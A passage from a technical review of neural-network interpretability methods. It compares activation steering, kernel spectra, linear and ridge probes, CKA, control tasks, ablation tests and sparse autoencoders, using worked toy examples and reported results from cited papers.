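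| Learned | Mean difference | 58.6% | 82.2% | 77.5% | 87.2% |
| Learned | Random | 46.5% | 72.4% | 63.1% | 65.6% |

At a fixed strength, logistic regression beat the RFM on all four models, and the mean difference beat it on three. Many of these gaps are small for a test with 50 prompts per task. The RFM ranked first or tied for first only when the strength was learned.

With a learned strength, a random direction steered Qwen better than the RFM direction did at a fixed strength. Much of the steering success must therefore come from learning when and how strongly to intervene, so successful steering is weak evidence that the RFM direction itself represents the concept.

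Random directions are also a useful check on monitoring. At the best layer for each task, a single RFM direction detected the concepts with 98% to 99% accuracy, but a random direction reached 87% to 95%. The gap was much wider when averaged over all layers, with RFM directions at 93% to 97% and random ones at 66% to 68%.

The choice of which token's activations to use can matter more than the choice of method. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, retested the 512 concepts on Llama-3.1-8B, taking activations from one of four formatting tokens at the end of every prompt. With RFM directions, the share of concepts they could steer ranged from 26.6% to 61.3% depending on the token, and the token used in the earlier study gave 49.3%. For fears alone, the range was 9.3% to 74.5%.

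For each layer, they then chose the token that paid the most attention to the words that evoked the concept, which raised the overall share to 78.2%. Replacing the yes/no labels with the amount of attention raised it above 90%. Choosing tokens this way also helped PCA, mean differences, and linear and logistic regression. A failed attempt to steer is therefore poor evidence that a model has no direction for a concept.

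### Steering with a nonlinear kernel

All these methods push every activation in the same direction at a given layer. In October 2026, Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Kernelized Activation Steering*, proposed a method in which the direction depends on the activation. It starts with activations a₁, a₂, … from examples of the behaviour to suppress and b₁, b₂, … from examples of the behaviour to produce, and gives any activation x the score

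s(x) = average of k(x, bⱼ) − average of k(x, aᵢ)

The method then moves x in the direction that raises this score fastest. With the linear kernel, that direction is the difference between the two means, which is the same for every x. With a Gaussian kernel, each example bⱼ pulls x towards itself and each aᵢ pushes it away, and these effects fade at large distances.

Suppose the unwanted examples lie at 0 on a line, with half the wanted ones at −1 and half at 1. Both groups have mean 0, so the difference between their means gives no direction to steer in. Steering with a Gaussian kernel and σ = 1 moves an activation at 0.2 towards 1 and one at −0.2 towards −1.

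Abdullaev and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions about six behaviours, such as flattering the user or preferring immediate rewards. They measured the average probability that a model gave to answers showing the behaviour. They chose the layer, strength and kernel using separate questions. In Gemma-2-9B, this probability was 21.8% without steering, 80.5% with mean differences and 83.9% with the kernel method. In Mistral-7B, the figures were 31.7%, 66.3% and 81.3%.

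The results depended heavily on the kernel. In Mistral, the five kernels scored between 66.0% and 81.1%, so the worst did no better than the mean difference. In Gemma, a method that uses several local directions instead of one scored 84.4%, slightly better than the kernel method. The tests didn't include RFM directions.

Steering also made the models worse at other tasks. The kernel method lowered the average score on five general benchmarks from 71.7% to 56.5% in Gemma and from 69.7% to 62.3% in Mistral. Mean differences lowered it less in Gemma, to 59.0%, and more in Mistral, to 58.8%.

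## How kernel spectra differ from probes

Researchers use a probe to test whether a representation contains a particular property, such as whether a word is a noun, which requires labelled examples of that property. They use a spectrum to see what varies most across a set of inputs, which requires no labels. A probe may decode a property perfectly even though the property accounts for almost none of the variance, so the two methods can give opposite impressions of how prominent that property is in a layer.

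### Probes as thermometers

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of a trained network. They compared these probes to thermometers because each one measures its own layer without affecting the network.

Alain and Bengio described the layer-by-layer kernel analysis of Montavon and colleagues as a similar starting point, though a probe can use more than the first d kernel principal components. Some layers of the Inception v3 image classifier had millions of activations per image, too many for a practical probe, so they kept a random subset. Unlike kernel PCA, random selection doesn't favour high-variance directions.

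In ResNet-50, the linear probes' error on ImageNet classes fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% after the last of 16 blocks, and rose only once, by one percentage point. No layer can contain more information about the image than the layer before it, so a linear probe measures how easily a linear classifier can identify the class from a layer, not how much information the layer contains.

Random weights can also make a property more accessible. On MNIST, the layers of an untrained network lowered the probes' test error from 8% to 2%. High probe accuracy on a trained network is evidence of learning only if it is higher than on an untrained one.

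### A ridge probe in terms of eigenvectors

For one common kind of probe, there is an exact link to the spectrum. A *ridge probe* chooses the weights w that minimize

|y − Xw|² + γ|w|²

where X contains the centred activations, y contains the centred labels and γ sets the penalty on large weights. Each eigenvector uᵢ of the Gram matrix has a matching direction vᵢ in activation space, with Xvᵢ = √λᵢ·uᵢ. Write w as a sum of these directions with coefficients cᵢ. (Anything perpendicular to all of them would add to the penalty without changing the fit.) If zᵢ = uᵢᵀy is the label's projection onto uᵢ, the problem splits into a separate one for each eigenvector, which is to minimize

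(zᵢ − √λᵢ·cᵢ)² + γcᵢ²

The minimum is at cᵢ = √λᵢ·zᵢ / (λᵢ + γ), so the fitted values are

ŷ = Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + γ) · zᵢuᵢ

The probe keeps a fraction λᵢ/(λᵢ + γ) of the label's projection onto each eigenvector. The fraction is close to 1 when the eigenvalue λᵢ is much larger than γ, ½ when they are equal, and close to 0 when λᵢ is much smaller. *Data-driven calibration of linear estimators with minimal penalties* (2009) gives the same result for any kernel.

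Kernel analysis with a cutoff at d keeps the first d projections in full and drops the rest. A ridge probe replaces this sharp cutoff with a gradual one. If γ is zero, the probe keeps the full projection onto every eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue, however small, so its fit doesn't depend on the sizes of those eigenvalues.

### A property with 0.2% of the variance

Suppose the layer in the four-input example has a third neuron, with activation 0.1 for cat and truck and −0.1 for dog and car. The Gram matrix then gains a third pattern, with an eigenvalue of 4 × 0.1² = 0.04. The table's last two columns show how much of each label a probe recovers.

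| Label | Eigenvalue | Share of variance | γ = 0 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals against vehicles | 16 | 79.8% | 100% | 80% |
| Cat and car against dog and truck | 4 | 20.0% | 100% | 50% |
| Cat and truck against dog and car | 0.04 | 0.2% | 100% | 1% |

Someone looking at the two leading eigenvectors would miss the new property, and the participation ratio rises only from 1.471 to 1.476. An unregularized probe reads the property perfectly by giving the third neuron a weight of 10. With γ = 4, the ridge penalty on that weight would be 400, far more than the error the weight removes, so the ridge probe uses a weight of about 0.1 and its outputs are only 1% of the correct size.

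Those small outputs still have the right signs, so a classifier that uses only the sign would get all four inputs right. The penalty does more harm when a label combines several patterns, as "is a cat" does, because it then shrinks the patterns unequally and turns the probe towards the high-variance directions.

More data helps the ridge probe recover the property but doesn't change the property's share of the variance, which stays at 0.2%. The probe improves because the eigenvalues grow with the number of inputs. With 100 copies of each input, the third eigenvalue is 4 and the probe recovers 50% of the label. With 10,000 copies, the probe recovers 99%.

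However, an unregularized probe with three neurons and a constant term can fit any labels on these four inputs, so a perfect fit proves very little, and the probe should be judged only by its accuracy on new inputs. If new activations include random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each neuron, the probe for the third property misclassifies 16% of new inputs, while a probe for "animal" misclassifies almost none.

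The example is consistent with the bound that Braun and colleagues proved for a label's projections onto eigenvectors with small eigenvalues. Ignoring their small error term, the constant C in that bound must be at least 0.25 for "animal" but at least 100 for the third property, where the bound therefore rules out very little.

### Low-variance properties in trained networks

Something similar happens in real networks. In one experiment from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, a small network learned to report two properties of a list of 32 binary digits. The easy property was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The network reported both perfectly on new inputs. According to Lampinen, the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance in its last hidden layer, and the hard one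 for about 5%.

When the researchers kept only the first two principal components, the network's accuracy on the easy property stayed perfect, but its accuracy on the hard one was at chance until they kept at least four. Training on more easy properties pushed the hard one into later components. Moving the activations along the direction for either property could reverse the network's answers about that property without changing its answers about the other, so the network used both.

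In the same experiment, a linear probe could decode the easy property with at least 98% accuracy from the last hidden layer of an untrained network, so high probe accuracy does not by itself show that a network learned a property during training.

The formula for the error of kernel regression, which combines the eigenvalues with the label's projections, also applies to linear readouts of trained networks. In *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023) used ridge regression on 516 layers of 32 image networks to predict recordings from the visual cortex. The formula predicted the test errors with an R² between 0.90 and 0.97. They then calculated the error that a network's first layer would have with the eigenvalues of its last layer, and the reverse. For V1, an early visual area, the first layer's eigenvalues gave lower errors, and the projections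 made little difference. For IT, a late area, the last layer's projections lowered the error.

### What CKA measures in terms of probes

CKA compares two Gram matrices without using labels, but it too has an interpretation in terms of linear readouts. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, choose readout weights w to maximize the inner product of the output Xw with the labels y, minus a penalty on large weights. Up to constant factors, the solution is w = Xᵀy, which gives the output Ky. A second network with Gram matrix L gives Ly. The agreement between the two readouts on this task is

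(Ky)·(Ly) = yᵀKLy

If we average over many tasks in which the labels of different inputs are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, the products of different labels average to zero and the squares average to 1. This leaves the sum of the diagonal entries of KL, which equals Σₐᵦ KₐᵦLₐᵦ, the numerator of CKA. Dividing by the Frobenius norms of the two matrices gives CKA, so CKA is the average agreement between two networks' linear readouts.

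These readouts differ from ordinary probes in that they multiply each projection zᵢ by λᵢ. Up to a constant, a ridge probe does the same when γ is far larger than every eigenvalue. Penalizing the size of the output instead of the weights gives unregularized least-squares readouts, and the average agreement is then a form of CCA. A ridge penalty between these two extremes leads to the GULP distance.

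The choice matters for low-variance properties. CKA between the three-neuron layer and the same layer without its third neuron is 0.999997, even though a probe can read the third property only from the full layer. The average agreement between unregularized readouts, normalized in the same way, is 0.82.

The average also covers an unusual family of tasks, in which labels are uncorrelated across inputs. In these tasks, a cat and a dog are no more likely to share a label than a cat and a truck, whereas in most tasks people care about, similar inputs tend to have similar labels. Harvey and colleagues give a version of the formula for other families of tasks, and another for finding the single task on which two networks' readouts agree most. These are more relevant than standard CKA for someone interested in a particular property.

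### When the probe does the work

A flexible enough probe can learn almost any task from a representation that preserves its inputs, even if the network has done nothing to make the task easier. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same at each occurrence, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can do well on this task only by memorizing words. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

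| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe could have reached most of its 97.3% accuracy by memorizing words, so this result is weak evidence about ELMo. It may not have memorized them, however, and probes with much less capacity to memorize did about equally well on the real task.

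Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2% compared with 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 compared with 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe on both tasks.

So control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that replacing a trained language model with a random one substantially lowered accuracy on the control task. Low selectivity may therefore reflect a layer that represents word identity clearly rather than an overly powerful probe.

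Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as a baseline in their 2026 survey, and newer studies have adapted the idea. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), which studies how models represent spelling, tests its probes on words they were not trained on, so memorizing words doesn't help. *Excess Separability* (2026) uses probes to detect whether a model has seen a benchmark's questions before. Because a probe might instead pick up surface differences between the two sets of questions, the study adds a second control, the best classifier that uses only those differences.

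The ridge formula suggests why a penalty on large weights can help. Random labels spread their power over many eigenvectors, including those with small eigenvalues, so the penalty suppresses them more than it suppresses a property concentrated in the leading eigenvectors. Hewitt and Liang found that the right penalty could make a probe selective without much loss of accuracy. But the same penalty hides real properties with low variance, as in the three-neuron example, so no single value of γ prevents a probe from both fitting random labels and missing real properties.

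### When the network ignores what the probe finds

A selective probe can still decode a property that the network doesn't use. To test whether the network uses the property, researchers often remove the probe's direction from the activations and see whether the network's performance drops.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that erasing the activations a probe reads usually fails to remove the property it detects. Suppose two neurons carry the same label y, and the probe reads only the first. Setting that neuron to zero disables the probe, but a new probe can read y from the second. If the network also uses the second neuron, its performance won't change, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't need the property.

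Jiang trained small models on tasks such as tracking how many brackets are open, or whether the number of 1s in a string so far is odd or even. When Jiang removed a probe's direction, a newly fitted probe recovered the original accuracy in every case checked. Jiang then removed one probe direction after another until no linear probe could beat chance, and compared the damage with that from removing a random subspace of the same size. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their relative accuracy when the probe directions were removed, but less than 3% when random subspaces were removed.

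This test can also be misleading when the removed direction has low variance. In a pretrained Mamba model fine-tuned on the odd-or-even task, removing the probe's direction lowered accuracy by only 0.02%. But that direction carried no more variance than a random one, so removing it barely changed the activations. Removing the full set of directions destroyed nearly all of the model's accuracy. Jiang also found that in every pretrained model, the layer with the most accurate probe came several blocks after the layer where removing the property did the most damage. The layer where a probe is most accurate is therefore a poor guide to where the network relies on the property. These tests cover only information that a linear probe can read.

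Other properties do seem to go largely unused. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to close brackets in the right order. On the harder versions of the task, probe predictions of nesting depth had a correlation of up to 0.67 with the true depth, but removing the depth directions didn't lower accuracy. Blocking attention from each closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with about one point for blocking a random connection.

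By Jiang's standard, the depth result is convincing only if a new probe also fails after the removal. Sharma and colleagues report that depth and distance directions play some part in computing where the model attends. The attention result is stronger because it identifies a step the model needs.

Large models also differ in how much they use the information a probe can decode. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) identified directions for relations such as the category a word belongs to. In Llama 3.1 8B, these directions decoded the relation and influenced the model's word predictions. In Qwen3 14B, they often decoded it reasonably well but had little influence on predictions.

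Eigenvectors need the same kind of test. Removing OLMo-2 7B's strongest directions showed that a large eigenvalue is no better evidence that the model uses a direction than an accurate probe is.

### Naming an eigenvector takes labels

To interpret an eigenvector as "animals against vehicles", a researcher either judges by eye what the inputs at each extreme have in common or compares the eigenvector's scores with labels for known properties. The second method amounts to a probe with a single direction, and it can go wrong in the same ways as other probes.

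Trying many eigenvectors makes chance matches more likely. With 100 inputs and a random label, the correlation with any one eigenvector is typically about 0.1, but the best match among 50 eigenvectors is typically about 0.25. Testing on new inputs can show whether a match is real, as with a probe. Even a real match may come from a property related to the labeled one. If all the animal photographs in the sample, and no others, have green backgrounds, the labels "animal" and "green" fit the eigenvector equally well.

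An *encoding probe* tests named properties but, like a kernel spectrum, gives more weight to those that explain more variance. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) uses ridge regression to predict a model's activations from properties such as syntax and speaker identity, whereas an ordinary probe predicts the properties from the activations. In the three-neuron example, this regression would attribute 0.2% of the variance to the third property, even though an ordinary probe can predict it perfectly. The method can show how prominent a property is, but only if the researcher included it.

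### Choosing between them

A probe is a better choice than a kernel spectrum when the property is known and labelled examples are available, especially if the property is rare or has low variance. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) still describes linear probing as one of the simplest and most widely used methods for finding concepts in language models. A negative result from a probe is weaker evidence than a positive one, because the property may be present in a nonlinear form or at a different token.

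A spectrum is more useful than a probe when nobody knows what to look for. For example, researchers found that an image classifier relied on the padding around aeroplane photographs, which they had no reason to label beforehand. Spectra also suit questions about a whole layer, such as whether a few outliers dominate it. Checking for such outliers is useful before fitting a ridge probe, because the same penalty can have very different effects on directions with different variances.

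The two methods also work well together. A researcher can use the leading eigenvectors to suggest properties, then label new inputs and test for each one with a probe. Projecting a probe's labels onto the eigenvectors shows whether the property is prominent in the layer or found mainly in its weakest directions. Recursive Feature Machines use the labels to change the kernel itself.

Neither kernel spectra nor probes are likely to find a low-variance property that nobody has thought to label. Examining every weak direction is impractical because most of them may be noise. Lampinen points out that in the network that learned one easy and one hard property, all but two dimensions of the last hidden layer must be irrelevant to the output. Interventions don't solve the problem either, because researchers can only test directions they have already found.

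## How kernel spectra differ from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), like a kernel spectrum, describes a layer without labels. PCA, the spectral method for the linear kernel, describes activations with perpendicular directions and ranks them by variance. An SAE instead uses many more directions, which need not be perpendicular, and assumes that each input activates only a few of them. When a layer stores features in superposition, this sparsity assumption can let an SAE identify directions that PCA can't.

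### What a sparse autoencoder minimizes

The SAE of Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, converts an activation vector x into a list of coefficients c, then rebuilds it as x̂:

c = ReLU(Mx + b), x̂ = Σᵢ cᵢfᵢ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The rows of M are the dictionary directions fᵢ, which all have length 1, and b is a learned offset. Training minimizes

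|x − x̂|² + α Σᵢ cᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes the total size of the coefficients. The directions need a fixed length because otherwise training could lengthen them and shrink the coefficients, which would reduce the penalty without changing x̂. A dictionary direction together with its coefficients is an *SAE feature*. Like an eigenvector, it is only a candidate for a feature of the network.

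*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes the same objective for Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model. It first rescales the activations so that their average squared length equals the number of dimensions. The scale matters because doubling every activation quadruples the squared error but only doubles the penalty. Many newer designs drop the penalty. A *TopK* SAE, for example, keeps the k largest coefficients for each input and sets the rest to zero.

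PCA minimizes reconstruction error alone. *Position* (2025) notes that it is the best possible autoencoder when the encoder and decoder are both linear. PCA with k components uses the same k directions for every input, while a sparse autoencoder can use a different small set for each.

### Three features in a plane

Suppose a layer with two neurons represents a player's move in rock–paper–scissors with three directions of length 1, at 120° to each other:

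rock = (1, 0), paper = (−½, √3/2), scissors = (−½, −√3/2)

Each input activates exactly one direction, and the three moves are equally common. The vectors add up to zero, so centring changes nothing. The average of x₁² is (1 + ¼ + ¼)/3 = ½, the average of x₂² is (0 + ¾ + ¾)/3 = ½, and the average of x₁x₂ is zero. The covariance matrix is therefore ½ times the identity, and both its eigenvalues are ½.

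Any two perpendicular directions in the plane are then equally good principal components. None of these pairs can match the features, since there are three features and no two of them are perpendicular. A plot of the inputs on any pair of components would still show three clusters, so the information is in the leading space. But the leading space of a real layer may contain thousands of features, which makes it impossible to plot.

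An SAE with three directions can solve the problem. If its directions are the true ones, a rock input has inner products of 1, −½ and −½ with them. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, leaving a single coefficient of 1 that reconstructs the input perfectly. The two axes and their opposites would also reconstruct every input, but the coefficients for paper would add to ½ + √3/2 ≈ 1.37. Over the three moves, the average total is 1.24, compared with 1 for the true directions.

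No other dictionary can do as well. The length of a sum of vectors is never more than the sum of their lengths, so if x = Σᵢ cᵢfᵢ and all the directions have length 1, then

|x| ≤ Σᵢ cᵢ

The two sides are equal only if every active direction points the same way as x. Each move has length 1, so the total reaches its minimum of 1 for all three moves only if the dictionary contains all three directions. The penalty makes the SAE's coefficients too small, but the directions are still correct. The loss for one move is (1 − c)² + αc, which is lowest at c = 1 − α/2, so with α = 0.1 the coefficient is 0.95 instead of 1.

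When the features occur with unequal frequencies, the eigenvalues are no longer equal, but PCA still doesn't find the features. With five rocks, three papers and two scissors, the linear Gram matrix has eigenvalues of 6.32 and 3.68 before centring. The first principal direction is about 10° from rock. The second must be perpendicular to the first, which puts it 20° from scissors and 40° from paper.

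### Marking the groups with a narrow Gaussian kernel

A nonlinear kernel can do better on the same ten inputs. The squared distance between any two different moves is 3, so a Gaussian kernel with σ² = 0.25 gives them a similarity of exp(−3/0.5) = e⁻⁶, or about 0.0025. Inputs with the same move have a similarity of 1. Before centring, these are the three leading eigenvectors, with the score that each one gives to every input of a kind:

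| Eigenvalue | Rock (5 inputs) | Paper (3 inputs) | Scissors (2 inputs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.00 | 0.447 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 3.00 | −0.002 | 0.577 | 0.004 |
| 2.00 | −0.001 | −0.004 | 0.707 |

Each eigenvector nearly marks one group, but only because the groups differ in size. With ten inputs of each kind, the leading eigenvector would give all 30 inputs the same score, and the other two would have equal eigenvalues.

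Features that occur together cause a more serious problem. Suppose some inputs describe the moves of two players, and one input activates both rock and paper. Its activation is (½, √3/2), which is at a squared distance of 1 from both the rock and paper activations. Its similarity to each is e⁻², or 0.14, so under the kernel the combination is almost a separate group instead of a member of both. If any three of 100 features can be active at once, there are 161,700 possible combinations. A kernel whose eigenvectors mark groups would need one for each combination, while a dictionary needs only 100 directions. A narrow kernel also separates inputs that have the same feature at different strengths, which an SAE can represent with different coefficients.

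SAEs still have this problem to some extent. Representing rock and paper with two dictionary directions takes coefficients that add up to 2, while a new direction for the combination needs a coefficient of only 1. If the features were perpendicular, the combined direction would need 1.41, which is still less than 2. So if two features often occur together and the dictionary has room, the penalty on the sum of coefficients favours storing the combination as if it were a single feature.

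### Superposition in the spectrum of WᵀW

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) studies when networks store features in overlapping directions. Its small network compresses feature values x into fewer dimensions as Wx, then reconstructs them as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), so each column of W is the direction for one feature. With five features that were always active and two dimensions, the network kept the two most important features in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three, much as PCA would. When the features were rarely active, it stored more of them, in directions that were not perpendicular. The SAE's assumption therefore suits rare features better than common ones.

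WᵀW is also a Gram matrix, but its rows and columns correspond to features instead of inputs. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) develop a theory of superposition from its spectrum. They add heads and tails to the rock, paper and scissors features. Heads and tails point in opposite directions along a third axis. The nonzero eigenvalues of WᵀW are then 2 for the coin axis and 3/2, which occurs twice, for the plane of the three moves. WWᵀ has the same nonzero eigenvalues, and its eigenvectors are directions in activation space. The spectrum separates the two games but still doesn't identify rock's direction within its plane.

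The theory uses a measure of how much of a dimension each feature has to itself:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Rock has inner products of 1, −½ and −½ with the three moves and 0 with the coin features, so its D is 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔. Heads has a D of ½. The D values of all five features add up to 3, the number of dimensions.

Ivanov and colleagues prove that whenever the total reaches this limit, every feature lies in a single eigenspace, which is the set of all eigenvectors of WWᵀ that share an eigenvalue. The argument has three steps:

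1. Split the squared length of Wᵢ among the eigenspaces. Then Dᵢ equals |Wᵢ|² divided by the average eigenvalue, weighted by these shares.
2. Define ℓᵢ as |Wᵢ|² times the average of 1/λ, with the same weights. The ℓᵢ always add up to the rank of W.
3. The average of 1/λ is at least 1 divided by the average of λ, and the two are equal only if a single eigenvalue is involved. So Dᵢ ≤ ℓᵢ, and the D's can add up to the rank only if each feature lies in one eigenspace.

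Different eigenspaces are perpendicular, so features interfere only with others in the same eigenspace. But two separate triangles of features would both have the eigenvalue 3/2 and so share one eigenspace, and the spectrum alone would not separate them.

In 3,200 training runs with 1,024 features and 16 to 512 dimensions, the features' D values added up to nearly the number of dimensions. Random directions would give a total of about nm/(n + m − 1) for n features in m dimensions. With 16 dimensions that is already 15.8, so the result is weak evidence of learning in the smallest networks. With 512 dimensions it is only 342, so training must have arranged the features more efficiently there. These toy models are the only ones in which Ivanov and colleagues checked that the total reaches its limit. Applying the theory to features in a language model also requires knowing the features' directions,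 W, which an SAE tries to find.

### Early comparisons with PCA and ICA

Cunningham and colleagues compared SAEs with spectral and other baselines on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They had a language model describe each direction from text that activated it, then use the description to predict the direction's activations on other text. They scored interpretability as the correlation between predicted and real activations. On average, SAE features scored higher than single neurons, random directions, principal components and the components from independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose values are statistically independent.

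The SAE's advantage shrank with depth. In layer 4 the SAE was only comparable to ICA, and in the final layer it had almost no advantage. Later features may be harder to describe from the text that activates them because they often relate to what the model will output next. The scoring may also disadvantage PCA, since one description has to cover both the positive and negative ends of a principal component, while SAE coefficients are never negative.

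A second experiment tested how editing activations affects the model's output. The model had to name the recipient in sentences where one person gives something to another. The researchers replaced parts of its activations with those from a sentence with a different recipient, aiming to reproduce the output for that sentence. Changing a few SAE features moved the output closer to this target than changing the same number of principal components. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage, so the benefit came from sparsity and not only from having more directions. But a stronger penalty worsened reconstruction, which limited how close the output could get.

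SAEs also reconstruct activations better than principal components do with the same number of coefficients. Delisle and Tan compared 64 active SAE features with 64 principal components, chosen either once for all activations or adaptively. The SAEs had lower error in both cases, but still left 12% to 33% of the variance outside the first principal component unexplained.

### PCA and SAEs on the same gradients

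Both methods can decompose gradients as well as activations, as Gradient Atoms did with a sparse dictionary. In *ELROND*, Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026) used SDXL-DMD, a text-to-image model, to generate 10,000 images from one prompt, such as "a picture of a cat". For pairs of images, they computed how the internal vector for the word "cat" would have to change to make the first image more like the second. They then ran both PCA and an SAE on 10,000 of these gradients, and each method produced a set of directions.

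SDXL-DMD is a faster version of SDXL that produces less varied images. To restore the variety, the researchers added random combinations of three directions to the word's vector. They then measured the distance between the resulting images and SDXL's own using FID, a standard score where lower is better.

| Concept | No added directions | PCA directions | SAE directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 37.55 | 26.57 | 26.35 |
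| Cat | 38.79 | 23.60 | 19.94 |
| Dog | 50.25 | 32.95 | 25.13 |
| Monster | 103.95 | 107.46 | 99.63 |
| Person | 86.94 | 47.35 | 38.90 |

The SAE did better on all five concepts, though only slightly for cars. Skierś and colleagues suggest that an SAE places more of its directions where gradients are common, so random choices among them resemble the real distribution. PCA describes only the space that the gradients span. Part of the gap may therefore come from choosing directions at random, which ignores the eigenvalues that measure the variance along each principal component.

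A vision-language model also rated what had changed between pairs of images. Both methods changed the intended object about equally (4.79 out of 5 for the SAE and 4.76 for PCA), but the SAE directions changed the background less (1.61 against 1.87). Some directions from each method had no clear meaning.

PCA was useful in another part of the same study. In a small model trained on images of coloured shapes, the researchers knew which directions controlled the images, and the leading principal components of the gradients covered 94% to 97% of the space spanned by those directions. This fits the example of the three moves, where PCA finds the right plane and an SAE finds the directions within it.

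### Untrained networks and random dictionaries

Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features can look meaningful even when the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In many settings, especially with larger models, the two sets of SAEs had similar interpretability scores. Scores were near chance only in a control that gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector, so the network received no consistent information about words.

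In random networks, SAE features mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens at every depth, while in trained networks they responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. An SAE on a random network may therefore be correctly describing the words in the text, and the interpretability score doesn't distinguish this from describing features the network has computed. Kernel spectra need the same random-network control, as Lin's modular-addition network showed.

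In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs recover known directions. They made each artificial activation in 100 dimensions by adding about 20 of 3,200 random directions, with some directions far more common than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, and TopK recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, so the task was solvable. A related design, BatchTopK, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 in that setting.

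Like a spectrum, these dictionaries favour common features, because leaving out a rare one adds little to the average reconstruction error.

They then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with some parts held at or near their random starting values. These baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. The baselines scored 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting concepts with a single SAE feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts in the model's output.

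However, the closest baseline was far from random. Training could rotate each direction as long as its cosine similarity with its starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. At that limit, a direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any perpendicular direction, which leaves considerable room for learning. With one SAE design, this baseline explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for full training and 58% for fixed directions. Fixed directions also did worse at editing facts, scoring 0.57 to 0.62 against 0.72 to 0.74. Training the directions helps, but common tests don't establish that the result is a correct list of the network's features. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a rejection of the method.

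### Features that change with the random seed

PCA gives the same answer each time, apart from ties and signs. An SAE starts from random weights and can settle on a different dictionary in each run. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, a small 2019 language model, changing only the starting weights. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if that run had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs. About half the features recurred in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. The unstable share fell with longer training but levelled off near 8% after 10 billion tokens.

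The unstable features tended to lie in a common region of activation space. The leading directions spanned by one run's unstable features described those of other runs almost as well as their own. When the researchers placed 20 of 100 true features in a shared plane in artificial data, SAEs recovered the plane, but individual features from it recurred only about a quarter of the time. Similarly, tied eigenvalues determine a subspace but not the individual eigenvectors within it. In GPT-2, though, the shared region was large, with an effective rank of about 60% of the layer's dimensions.

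Most of the unstable features had little effect. Removing random groups of them harmed reconstruction and next-word prediction much less than removing a quarter as many stable features. But Delisle and Tan found that 47 of the 50 most important features in GPT-2, ranked by the damage from removing them, did not recur in another run. The results are compatible because this pattern holds only at the very top of the ranking. Over all features, importance and stability had a weak positive correlation.

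TopK SAEs learn different features in different runs because massive activations create a dominant first principal component. An SAE can rebuild this component with one direction that points along it, or with several partly aligned directions whose other components cancel. For example, two directions at 45° on either side need coefficients of 0.71 each, a total of 1.41 instead of 1. A penalty on total coefficient size is therefore smaller for the single direction, by the same inequality as in the three-feature example. TopK has no such penalty, so different runs end up with different combinations. In GPT-2, adding a small penalty raised the share of top-50 features that recurred across runs from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in reconstruction error.

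Another remedy is to remove the first principal component before training the SAE and add it back afterwards. Delisle and Tan found that this raised the recurrence of the top 50 features in the affected models from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. It also improved reconstruction of the remaining variance, by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. A standard SAE on that model explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component.

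### Improvements and how to measure them

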